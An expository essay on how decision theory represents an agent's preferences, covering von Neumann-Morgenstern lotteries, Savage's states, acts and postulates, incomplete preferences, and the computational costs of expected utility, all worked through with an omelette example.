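# How to represent an AI agent's preferences: lotteries, states and outcomes, propositions, and other frameworks

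## What it means to represent an agent's preferences

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can favour one option over another and act accordingly, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Representing its preferences means describing them mathematically, usually with numbers, so that one can work out what it would choose. Decision theorists disagree about what the options in such a description should be. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes with the probabilities given. The statistician Leonard Savage worked with acts whose results depend on the state of the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked with propositions, which may be true or false. Later writers have tried computer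 programs, remembered cases, histories and sentences. Most of these proposals share a few ideas, which a decision about breakfast can illustrate.

### Preferences and utilities

A preference relation ranks an agent's options. The usual notation is A ≼ B for "the agent finds B at least as good as A". Theorists generally require the relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options in the set, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if A ≼ B and B ≼ C imply A ≼ C.

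Completeness and transitivity can both be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The money pump is a well-known defence of transitivity. Suppose an agent will swap A for B, then B for C, and will then pay a small sum to swap C for A. After each round, the agent has A again but less money.

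In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) tied preference to choice. Roughly, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose that act when only those two were available. Because an indifferent agent would also have to pick one, he suggested testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one act, then to the other, and seeing whether the agent's choice follows the bonus. He admitted that the tester must already know what counts as a tiny bonus for this agent, but he still thought the test was better than asking the agent to look inward and report.

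Utility is a number attached to an outcome, and an outcome (Savage calls this a "consequence") is what the agent gets, described in every respect the agent cares about. The number need not measure pleasure or welfare. In Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever moves the agent, including cravings, moral commitments and the wish to be a certain kind of person. A parent who accepts hardship for a child's sake may be maximising utility in this sense.

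A representation theorem shows that any preference relation obeying certain axioms can be described by numbers. In the simplest case, an agent has a complete, transitive ranking of finitely many options, and each option's score is the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Then A ≼ B exactly when A's score is no higher than B's. The agent always favours the higher score, so we can describe it as maximising utility without assuming that it knows any scores. These scores are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, which is not enough for decisions under uncertainty.

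### The omelette

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook must use the sixth egg now or waste it. There are three possible acts: break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. A state is a way things might be that the agent's choice does not affect, specific enough to determine what each act leads to. Here there are two states, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, so there are six outcomes.

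Savage's table has no numbers. The ones below are made up, for a cook who thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the egg is good.

| Act | Egg is good (0.9) | Egg is rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 1 | No omelette, five good eggs wasted: 0 | 0.90 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 0.9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 0.6 | 0.87 |
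| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted: 0.65 | Five-egg omelette: 0.7 | 0.655 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by the probability of the state that yields it. In symbols, if f is an act and f(s) is its outcome in state s, then

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states. For the three acts this gives:

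- bowl: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- saucer: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87
- throw away: 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.655

So the cook breaks the egg into the bowl, which is better by a small margin. With these utilities, the bowl is best when the probability of a good egg is above 6/7 (about 0.86), the saucer is best between 2/7 and 6/7, and throwing the egg away is best below 2/7.

The example also shows why ordinal scores are too weak. If the utility of a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the order of the six outcomes stays the same, but using the saucer now has an expected utility of 0.951 and ranks above using the bowl. The ranking of the acts therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Changing the zero point or the unit, for example by multiplying every utility by ten and adding three, has no effect on the ranking. Decision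 theorists call such a scale an interval scale, and temperature in degrees Celsius is another example.

### From preferences back to numbers

The calculation started with probabilities and utilities and ended with a ranking of acts. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, rework the omelette example and argue that a real cook would decide this way, by considering how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much of a nuisance the washing-up would be. The representation theorems for expected utility instead start with a preference relation that satisfies certain axioms and derive utilities whose probability-weighted averages reproduce the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities and derived the utilities, while Savage derived both.

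Three acts are far too few to determine an agent's probabilities and utilities. A second cook might give the egg only a 0.6 chance of being good but mind a ruined breakfast less, giving it a utility of 0.5 instead of 0. Her expected utilities are 0.80 for the bowl, 0.78 for the saucer and 0.67 for throwing the egg away. She ranks the three acts exactly as the first cook does, so nobody could tell from the ranking which cook thinks the egg is more likely to be good. Gaifman and Liu point out that with finitely many events, preferences usually constrain the probabilities and utilities without fixing them. To fix them, a theorist has to assume that the agent has preferences over a much larger set of options, including many that no one will ever offer it. Much of the argument about bounded agents, meaning agents with limited memory, computing time and powers of deduction, is about that assumption.

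### Describing choices and computing them

An agent's choices can be described as maximising expected utility even if the agent doesn't compute expected utilities and pick the largest. For example, a cook might follow a rule his grandmother taught him, which is to break an egg into the bowl if it is in date and into a saucer otherwise. If his choices maximise expected utility under some assignment of probabilities and utilities, the description is true of him, although he has never multiplied a utility by a probability.

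Orthodox decision theory makes only the claim about description, or else uses expected utility as a standard for judging choices. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, the theory assesses the output of a decision procedure, and rational agents need only act as if they maximised expected utility. Savage accepted that his axioms could be read as a crude prediction of how people behave, but he mainly wanted them for checking that his own decisions were consistent, much as logic is used to check beliefs.

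There is also a dispute about whether the numbers correspond to something inside the agent. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) distinguishes a mentalistic reading, on which probabilities and utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers mostly favour the mentalistic reading, but *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (Thoma 2021) argues that even someone who wants to explain choices by beliefs and desires should understand the preferences in the models behaviourally.

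A set of preferences can fit more than one account of the agent's beliefs, which is a difficulty for the mentalistic reading. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives several examples, including one in which each probability p becomes 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. The omelette cook would then believe to degree 9.1 that the egg is good and to degree 1.9 that it is rotten. Suppose he scores each act by multiplying each utility in its row by the matching degree of belief, adding the results, and then subtracting both utilities. The acts score 8.1, 7.83 and 5.895, exactly nine times their expected utilities. The same holds for any other act one might add, so none of his choices could be evidence for one account over the other.

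The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that inference to the best explanation still favours the ordinary account. That inference is reasonable when there is no other evidence, but much weaker when there is independent evidence of how the agent decides, such as the grandmother's rule. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, arguing that representation theorems cannot serve as the foundation of decision theory.

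The claim about description holds for a bounded agent only if the agent's choices fit the axioms across the whole set of options. This requires no arithmetic at the moment of choice, but consistency on that scale can be hard to achieve. Savage noted that a person who believed everything that followed from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. His theory describes an idealised person who makes no logical mistakes, and it does not explain how a bounded agent could come close to that ideal.

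### Four ways to go through every possible world

A common complaint about expected utility is that it forces an agent to enumerate all possible worlds. A world is a possibility specific enough to settle the truth of every proposition. If n yes-or-no facts can vary independently, they combine in 2ⁿ ways. Savage considers a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, and gets 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Three hundred facts give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

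The number of probabilities grows at the same rate. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock notes that a complete probability distribution over n simple propositions needs a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. The only general constraint is that they sum to 1, so the dozen eggs leave 4,095 probabilities to choose freely. Pollock calls it "totally unrealistic" to assume that anyone starts a problem already having all of them.

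But "enumerate" can mean at least four things, and an agent might manage some of them without the others.

It might mean being able to conceive of each world as a distinct possibility. A cook who never considers that the sixth egg might be hard-boiled fails to do this, even before calculating anything.

Representing an agent's preferences might mean ranking options that assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. In the omelette example, if an option can assign any of the six outcomes to each of the two states, there are 6² = 36 options, of which the cook can carry out only three. With 4,096 states and the same six outcomes, the number of options has 3,188 digits. The agent doesn't have to list them all, but it does need a preference between any two, at least in the sense of being disposed to choose one if offered both.

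Representing an agent's preferences might mean storing a number for each world. This takes memory, but a compact rule can sometimes replace the full list. Suppose that each of a dozen eggs is good with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. Storing 0.9 is then enough, because the probability of any of the 4,096 combinations of good and bad eggs can be calculated by multiplication when it is needed.

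Or it might mean summing over the worlds one at a time. That takes computing time, but there are shortcuts here too. The event that at least one of those eggs is rotten contains 4,095 of the 4,096 possibilities, but we can find its probability without adding up 4,095 terms. If each egg independently has a 0.1 chance of being rotten, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 0.72. If the eggs' conditions depend on one another in complicated ways, there may be no such formula.

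Storing and summing are burdens only for an agent that decides by computing an average. The requirement to rank all those options applies however the agent makes its decisions, because a theorem that assumes these preferences does not apply to an agent that lacks them. An objection to the computing procedure may therefore not apply to the theorem, and a better way to compute the average does not help an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

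A dispute over what an agent's beliefs and values are about underlies these demands. In Savage's framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent has beliefs about states and desires for outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* instead takes Jeffrey's view that people both believe and desire propositions. Someone who wants tea wants it to be true that she drinks some, and owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy her. Theorists also disagree about whether the objects of belief and desire must be complete worlds. If a dozen eggs include one brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is true in 2,048 of the 4,096 possible combinations of good and rotten eggs. A cook can have a view on how likely that is, and how bad it would be, without settling anything about the other eleven. Some theorists treat such a view as a summary of the probabilities and utilities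 of individual worlds. Others, including Abram Demski, who reopened the question in 2020 for researchers on the mathematics of idealised agents, hold that an agent can have the view without having utilities for worlds.

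## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: preferences over probability distributions

At the start of the twentieth century, some economists doubted that utility could be a number. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the ordinalists, among them Vilfredo Pareto, held that people's choices were the only secure basis for claims about utility. A woman who picks tea over coffee shows that tea has more utility for her, but no choice among drinks could show that it has twice as much. Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by considering choices between gambles. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we can ask how large a risk of getting milk she would accept for a chance of tea, rather than take coffee for certain. The larger the risk she accepts, the closer coffee is to milk on her utility scale.

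The options in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory are lotteries. If p and q are lotteries and α is a probability, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q gives the agent p with probability α and q otherwise. The theory treats a mixture as one lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. A 0.5 chance of playing a lottery that yields a six-egg omelette with probability 0.9 counts as a 0.45 chance of that omelette.

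### The axioms and the theorem

Write p ≺ q when the agent strictly prefers q, and p ~ q when it is indifferent. Two of the theory's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

- Continuity: if p ≼ q ≼ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. In symbols, q ~ αr + (1 − α)p for some α from 0 to 1.
- Independence: for any lottery r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≼ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≼ αq + (1 − α)r.

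The continuity axiom rules out outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. Suppose a cook prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one, and either to fatal food poisoning. Continuity then implies that he would accept some risk of death for the sixth egg, if the risk were small enough. This is less reckless than it sounds, since people take a similar risk when they drive to the shop for eggs.

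Under independence, a part that two lotteries share should not affect which one an agent prefers. Suppose a cook chooses between two lotteries before a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a guest makes breakfast whichever lottery the cook chose. If it lands tails, the cook gets the lottery he chose. Under independence, he should choose the one he would have chosen without the coin, since his choice makes no difference when the guest cooks.

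An agent that cares about risk itself may not satisfy this axiom. The cook might hate suspense, and so value an omelette more when it is guaranteed. A defender of the axiom can include the suspense in the outcome, calling it "a six-egg omelette after an anxious wait". But the cook must then rank a lottery that yields this outcome with certainty, and it is hard to see what he would be anxious about.

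The theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. A preference relation over them satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

p ≼ q exactly when Σ p(x) · u(x) ≤ Σ q(x) · u(x),

where p(x) is the probability that p gives to outcome x. The utility function is unique up to its unit and its zero point. Another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b for some positive a and some b.

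### The standard gamble

The proof uses a measuring procedure called the standard gamble. We assign a utility of 1 to the best of the six omelette outcomes (a six-egg omelette) and 0 to the worst (no omelette and five good eggs wasted). To find the utility of a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, we offer the cook a choice between that outcome for certain and a spinner that yields the best outcome with probability α and the worst with probability 1 − α.

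He takes the certain omelette and washes the saucer at α = 0.5, but takes the spinner at α = 0.99. By continuity, he is indifferent at some value in between. That value is 0.9, so the outcome has a utility of 0.9. (This is unrelated to the 0.9 probability that his egg is good.) The same procedure gives utilities of 0.7 for the five-egg omelette, 0.65 for the five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted, and 0.6 for the five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash.

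Each outcome has only one such value of α. A spinner with α = 0.9 differs from one with α = 0.8 only in a tenth of the circle, where it yields the best outcome instead of the worst. By independence, the cook's preference between the two depends only on that tenth, so he prefers the spinner with the higher α.

Independence also allows us to replace any outcome in a lottery with its standard gamble, leaving the lottery exactly as good as before. Breaking the egg into a saucer gives a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth a 0.9 chance of the best, and a 0.1 chance of an outcome worth a 0.6 chance of the best. Altogether that is worth a

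0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. The bowl is worth a 0.90 chance. The cook prefers the higher chance, so he prefers the bowl. On this scale, the expected utility of a lottery is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for it.

The utility function u is unique except for its unit and zero. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. If v also represents the cook's preferences, then any outcome x must have the same expected value under v as its standard gamble, so v(x) = u(x) · v(b) + (1 − u(x)) · v(w). Rearranging gives v(x) = [v(b) − v(w)] · u(x) + v(w), where multiplying by v(b) − v(w) changes the unit and adding v(w) changes the zero.

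The standard gamble can measure value on a smooth scale even when goods come only in whole units, as eggs do, because the probabilities can vary as finely as anyone likes. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an essay on cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in general. But the scale mixes how much someone values an outcome with how they feel about risk. A cook might insist on a 0.9 chance before gambling because he barely minds the sure alternative of washing a saucer or because he hates taking risks with breakfast, and the scale doesn't distinguish between the two.

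### The omelette without its states

As lotteries, the cook's three acts are:

- bowl: a six-egg omelette with probability 0.9, and no omelette with five good eggs wasted with probability 0.1
- saucer: a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash with probability 0.9, and a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash with probability 0.1
- throw away: a five-egg omelette with one good egg wasted with probability 0.9, and a five-egg omelette with probability 0.1

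The sixth egg's condition no longer appears as a state. A spinner that ruined breakfast one time in ten would give the same lottery as breaking the egg into the bowl, so the two are the same option in this theory. If the egg were equally likely to be good or rotten, betting that it was good would also be the same lottery as betting that it was rotten, given the same prize.

This matters when the cook learns something. Suppose he puts the egg in water and it floats, which suggests that it is old. He should now raise his probability that using the bowl will ruin breakfast. But the original lottery gives ruin a 0.1 chance without recording that a rotten egg would be the cause, so he can't work out the new probability from the lottery alone.

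The theory also takes the 0.9 as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted probabilities as long-run frequencies, which suits spinners and dice. To assign a frequency to a particular egg, the cook would have to decide whether to count all past eggs, only those from this shop, or only those that spent a fortnight in this fridge. Savage instead derived probabilities from preferences, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann later did so using acts that yield a lottery in each state.

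Known probabilities can, however, distinguish the two cooks, who ranked the three acts identically. The second cook minds a ruined breakfast less, and gives it 0.5 on a scale where the six-egg omelette is 1 and the six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is 0.9. In the standard gamble, she is therefore indifferent between the omelette with a saucer to wash and a spinner with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of a ruined breakfast, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The first cook needs a 0.9 chance of the best outcome. Once an observer knows a cook's utilities, he can learn how likely she thinks the egg is to be good by finding a spinner she would be as happy to bet on as the egg.

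### What the agent has to rank

Completeness requires the cook to compare every pair of lotteries over the outcomes, including lotteries that none of the cook's acts could produce. Even if probabilities are restricted to whole percentages, the six omelette outcomes give 96,560,646 lotteries, of which the cook can produce only three.

If he satisfies the axioms, however, four standard gambles determine his entire ranking, because the best and worst outcomes already have utilities. An agent that stores six utilities and can take averages has a preference between any two of those 96 million lotteries, even if it has never considered most of them.

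Expected utility saves less work when there are many outcomes, because each one still needs its own utility. If thirty yes-or-no details of the cook's morning matter to him, there are 2³⁰ outcomes, about 1.07 billion. Measuring their utilities at one standard gamble a second would take 34 years. Fewer measurements would be enough only if the utilities followed a pattern, for instance if each detail added a fixed amount regardless of the others.

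### Preferences without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted their own assumption that a person can always decide which of two alternatives he prefers. In a passage that Manolo Sr. (2002) quotes in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, they suggested that dropping this assumption would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea.

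Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out such a theory. (The Manolo Sr. paper is a pseudonymous draft with the same title.) They replace the single utility function with a set U of utility functions, so that

p ≼ q exactly when Σ p(x) · u(x) ≤ Σ q(x) · u(x) for every u in U.

The agent finds q at least as good as p only if every function in the set U gives q at least as high an expected utility as p. The proof that such a set exists keeps transitivity and independence but uses a slightly stronger form of continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, the same must hold for the lotteries that the two sequences approach. The outcomes must also form a compact metric space, which any finite set of outcomes does. U is unique apart from functions that add no information, such as rescaled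 versions or averages of functions already in it.

Suppose the cook can't decide how much he minds washing up, so he has two utility functions. The first is the one already given. The second raises the utilities of the two saucer outcomes from 0.9 to 0.99 and from 0.6 to 0.69.

| Act | Minds washing up | Hardly minds | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Saucer | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.915 |
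| Throw away | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

The cook prefers both the bowl and the saucer to throwing the egg away, but he has no preference between the bowl and the saucer. Savage's test with a small bonus shows that this isn't indifference. With a bonus worth 0.01, the saucer gets 0.88 on one function and 0.97 on the other. An indifferent cook would now choose the saucer, but it still scores higher than the bowl on only one of the two functions.

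In 1962, Aumann had instead looked for a single utility function that gives q a higher expected utility than p whenever the agent strictly prefers q to p, and gives them equal expected utilities whenever the agent is indifferent. The average in the last column is such a function for this cook. It ranks the saucer above the bowl, but the cook has no such preference, and the average alone doesn't show this. As Manolo Sr. points out, maximising an Aumann utility finds one option to which the agent prefers no other, while the full set of functions can be used to find all such options.

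Manolo Sr. also suggests that the agent may be a group. If two people share the kitchen and each has a utility function, the pair may rank one breakfast above another only when neither person objects. Another reason to allow gaps in the ranking is that a bounded agent may have no view about lotteries over outcomes it can barely describe. With a set of utility functions, the agent doesn't have to rank everything, but it may have to calculate an average for each function instead of just one.

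Some theorists argue that a trader could exploit the gaps in the cook's preferences, for example by getting him to swap the saucer for the bowl and then the bowl for a slightly worse version of the saucer. Others reply that the cook can avoid the loss by remembering what he has given up and refusing anything worse. Theorists then disagree about whether an agent that follows this rule still has incomplete preferences or has in effect completed them through its past choices.

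### Using a distribution without listing its outcomes

In the comments on his 2020 post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski complained that calculating with complete outcomes seems to require imagining very detailed scenarios. A commenter who favoured von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach replied that one can think about a probability distribution over outcomes without imagining each one, just as one can understand the normal curve without imagining each real number.

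The commenter also thought that this was closer to how people decide. He said he uses something like a rough distribution to consider what is likely to happen if he acts and how good it would be. But another reader reported that he pictures the options and does not then apply a utility function to the pictures. Introspection is unlikely to settle the matter, but it is easier to check whether the reply works mathematically.

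Expected utility can sometimes be computed without going through every outcome if the distribution and the utility function both have simple formulas. For example, a normal distribution is determined by its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and if the utility of x is x², the expected utility is μ² + σ². But an arbitrary distribution over 1.07 billion worlds might have no description shorter than a list of 1.07 billion probabilities.

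A Bayesian network is a common way to describe such a distribution compactly. It is a diagram whose arrows run from some variables, called parents, to the variables that depend directly on them, and never form a loop. For each variable, the agent stores the probability that it is true given each combination of its parents' values. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 2³ = 8 numbers. Thirty such variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, which determine the probabilities of all 1.07 billion worlds. To find the probability of a world, the agent multiplies thirty numbers, one for each variable.

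The method also works when the variables are not independent. Suppose the fridge fails overnight with probability 0.05. If it fails, each of a dozen eggs is rotten with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The fridge and the eggs make 2¹³ = 8,192 worlds, but three numbers describe the distribution. The probability that at least one egg is rotten is

0.95 × (1 − 0.95¹²) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.5¹²) ≈ 0.49.

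A cook who gave each egg the correct 0.0725 chance of being rotten, but treated the eggs as independent, would calculate a 0.59 chance of finding at least one rotten egg. This is too high because rotten eggs tend to come together.

This answers part of John Pollock's complaint that nobody starts with a probability for every combination of facts. An agent with a good network can calculate those probabilities when it needs them. However, the network doesn't reduce the number of utilities. If every combination of thirty facts has its own unrelated utility, the agent must still store 1.07 billion of them. If utility is instead a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable, the agent can calculate its average from each variable's probabilities separately.

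### Estimating by sampling

Even without a convenient formula for the average, an agent can estimate it. It draws worlds at random according to the probabilities that follow from an act, works out the utility of each, and averages the results. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the n samples are independent, an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the chance of a large error:

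P(|sample average − expected utility| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.05, which requires n to be at least 738. The number of worlds does not appear in the formula, so 738 samples are enough for thirty variables or three hundred. With thirty variables, the agent has to consider 738 detailed scenarios instead of all 1.07 billion.

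An agent that decides this way satisfies the axioms only approximately. The expected utilities of the bowl and the saucer differ by only 0.03, but if the omelette cook drew 738 fresh samples for each act whenever he had to choose, he would rank the saucer above the bowl less than 1% of the time. If two lotteries were almost equally good, his choice between them would vary from one occasion to the next. Completeness and transitivity would hold for the expected utilities he was estimating, but not always for his choices.

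Rare disasters are a more serious problem. If an act has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing the cook, 738 samples will contain no deaths about 93% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but an error of 0.05 is no longer small. Suppose the cook would accept at most a one-in-10,000 risk of death to turn a ruined breakfast into a six-egg omelette. If death now has a utility of 0 and the six-egg omelette a utility of 1, the ruined breakfast has a utility of 0.9999, and the gap between the bowl and the saucer shrinks from 0.03 to 0.000003. Under Hoeffding's formula, an estimate 10,000 times as precise needs 100 million times as many samples. The cook could deliberately sample deaths more often and give each one less weight, but he would have to know beforehand which cases could kill him.

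The formula also assumes that utility has an upper and a lower limit. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that philosophers disagree about this, since there might be an endless series of outcomes, each better than the last by the same amount. Without both limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives no number of samples that is sure to be enough.

Sampling is also harder when the agent has observed something. Without observations, the agent can easily sample from a Bayesian network by drawing a value for each variable after its parents, so one sample of thirty variables takes thirty random draws. But suppose the cook notices a smell that had one chance in a million. If he discards every sampled world without the smell, he will need about 738 million samples to keep 738.

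There are better methods, but probably none that is fast for every network. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probability of one thing given another is NP-hard. Both problems are hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Some variables stand for the puzzle's unknowns, others for its conditions, and one is true only if all the conditions hold. Determining whether that last variable could be true amounts to solving the puzzle. Limiting each variable to three parents doesn't prevent this, because a condition such as "A or B or not C" needs only three. These results concern the worst case, and the exact calculation is fast in networks shaped like trees.

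This difficulty can remain even if the agent never assigns a utility to a complete world. Demski concedes in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that expectations can still become extremely difficult to compute when the agent's initial probabilities are complicated.

Lotteries also leave out information that would make sampling more efficient. Suppose the cook wants to be 95% sure that his samples will rank the bowl above the saucer. If he samples the two lotteries separately, a general form of Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with 1,815 samples of each. He needs only 816 imagined eggs if he considers what both acts would do with each one, because for any given egg the bowl is either 0.1 better or 0.6 worse. But then he has to know which outcomes go with the same egg, and the lotteries don't contain that information.

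Finally, the agent needs a probability distribution to sample from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities as given, and a network of 240 numbers is useful only if someone has chosen the right arrows and reasonable numbers. The cook might build the network from his beliefs about the shop, the fridge and the egg, but those are beliefs about states, and we can't infer them from his preferences over lotteries.

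## Savage: acts that map states to outcomes

Savage set out to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already tried this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", which Gaifman and Liu summarise. Ramsey considered gambles of the form "α if p is true, β if p is false", where α and β stood for the values of whole possible worlds. To start measuring, he needed a proposition that the person believed to degree 1/2 and did not care about for its own sake. Savage instead described what the agent is uncertain about (the states) separately from what it might get (the outcomes), and had the agent rank acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state.

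### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Each row of the omelette table is an act. An event is a set of states. If each state specifies which of a dozen eggs are rotten, the event that exactly one is rotten contains 12 of the 4,096 states.

The agent ranks only acts. We say it prefers tea to coffee if it prefers the constant act that yields tea in every state to the one that yields coffee in every state.

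We can also splice two acts, f and g, by taking f's outcomes in the states where some event happens and g's outcomes in all the others. As Gaifman and Liu point out, Savage took it for granted that the result is always another act.

### The seven postulates

Some of Savage's postulates concern preferences given an event E. The agent prefers g to f given E if it prefers g to f once both acts are altered to yield the same outcomes outside E. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event. The null events turn out to be those with probability 0.

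- P1: The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle): If two acts yield the same outcomes in some states, the agent's preference between them depends only on the other states.
- P3: Given any event that is not null, the agent ranks outcomes as it ranks them outright.
- P4: If the agent would rather bet on E than on F for one prize, it would rather bet on E than on F for any other prize.
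- P5: The agent strictly prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
- P6: Suppose the agent prefers g to f, and pick any outcome x. We can divide the states into finitely many events so that, if we change either f or g to yield x throughout any one of those events, the agent still prefers g to f.
- P7: If, given an event, the agent finds f at least as good as every outcome that g might yield there, then it finds f at least as good as g given that event. Likewise, if it finds f no better than any of those outcomes, it finds f no better than g.

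P3 can rule out reasonable preferences. A cook who wants a cold drink on a warm day and a hot drink on a chilly one violates it if the outcomes are simply "cold drink" and "hot drink". The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, for instance as "a cold drink on a warm day". But a constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so it would have to give "a cold drink on a warm day" even on a chilly day, and it is unclear how that could happen.

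P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) reports a proof by Hartmann that P3 follows from the other postulates if the theory includes such acts. If every act has finitely many outcomes, the theory still needs P3.

### The sure-thing principle

The following four acts use the cook's outcomes and the same made-up numbers as before.

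| Act | Egg is good (0.9) | Egg is rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six-egg omelette | Five-egg omelette | 0.97 |
| B | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette | 0.88 |
| C | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted | 0.90 |
| D | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | No omelette, five good eggs wasted | 0.81 |

A and B yield the same outcome if the egg is rotten. The cook prefers A because it saves him washing a saucer if the egg is good. C and D differ from A and B only in that a rotten egg ruins breakfast. By P2, the cook must also prefer C to D, since the outcome they share gives him no reason to choose one over the other. A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.09, and C's exceeds D's by the same amount, because the shared outcome adds equally to both acts in each pair.

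The principle gets its name from a consequence of P1 and P2. If an agent prefers g to f given E, and also given that E doesn't happen, then it prefers g to f. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of someone who would rather read than jog if it is cloudy, and also if it isn't. That person should prefer reading without checking the weather. To prove the principle, we can turn f into g in two steps, first replacing f's outcomes in E with those of g and then replacing the rest. Each step improves the act, so by transitivity g is better than f.

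This result does not help the cook choose among his three available acts, since none of them is better than another in both states. He has to weigh the states against each other.

Many people violate P2 when they don't know the odds. The following example is adapted from one that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, with eggs in place of coloured balls. A box holds thirty eggs. Ten are brown, and the other twenty are white or speckled in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one egg at random. Many people would rather bet on brown than on white, because they know that brown has a one-in-three chance. They would also rather bet on "white or speckled" than on "brown or speckled", because they know that "white or speckled" has a two-in-three chance. This pattern violates P2 because the two choices differ only in what the bets pay if the egg is speckled, and within each choice both bets pay the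 same in that case. No assignment of probabilities fits the pattern, because it would have to make brown both more and less likely than white. Savage's defenders regard the pattern as a mistake, while his critics think it is reasonable to avoid unknown odds.

### From bets to probabilities

The proof of Savage's theorem begins by using bets to rank events by likelihood. A bet on an event yields a better outcome if the event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. Suppose the cook would rather have a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is good and a ruined breakfast if it is rotten than the other way round. Then we say he finds a good egg more likely than a rotten one. P5 guarantees that he prefers some outcome to another, so there are two outcomes to bet with, and P4 guarantees that any other such pair would give the same ranking.

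Mayo-Wilson proves in detail that, under P1 to P5, this ranking of events behaves as a ranking by probability should. It is complete and transitive, the impossible event is at the bottom, and the certain event is strictly above it. If an event G overlaps neither E nor F, adding G to both does not change their order. This last property follows from P2. A bet on E and a bet on F both yield the worse outcome if G happens. If we change that shared outcome to the better one, we get bets on "E or G" and "F or G", and by P2 the agent's preference between the two bets stays the same.

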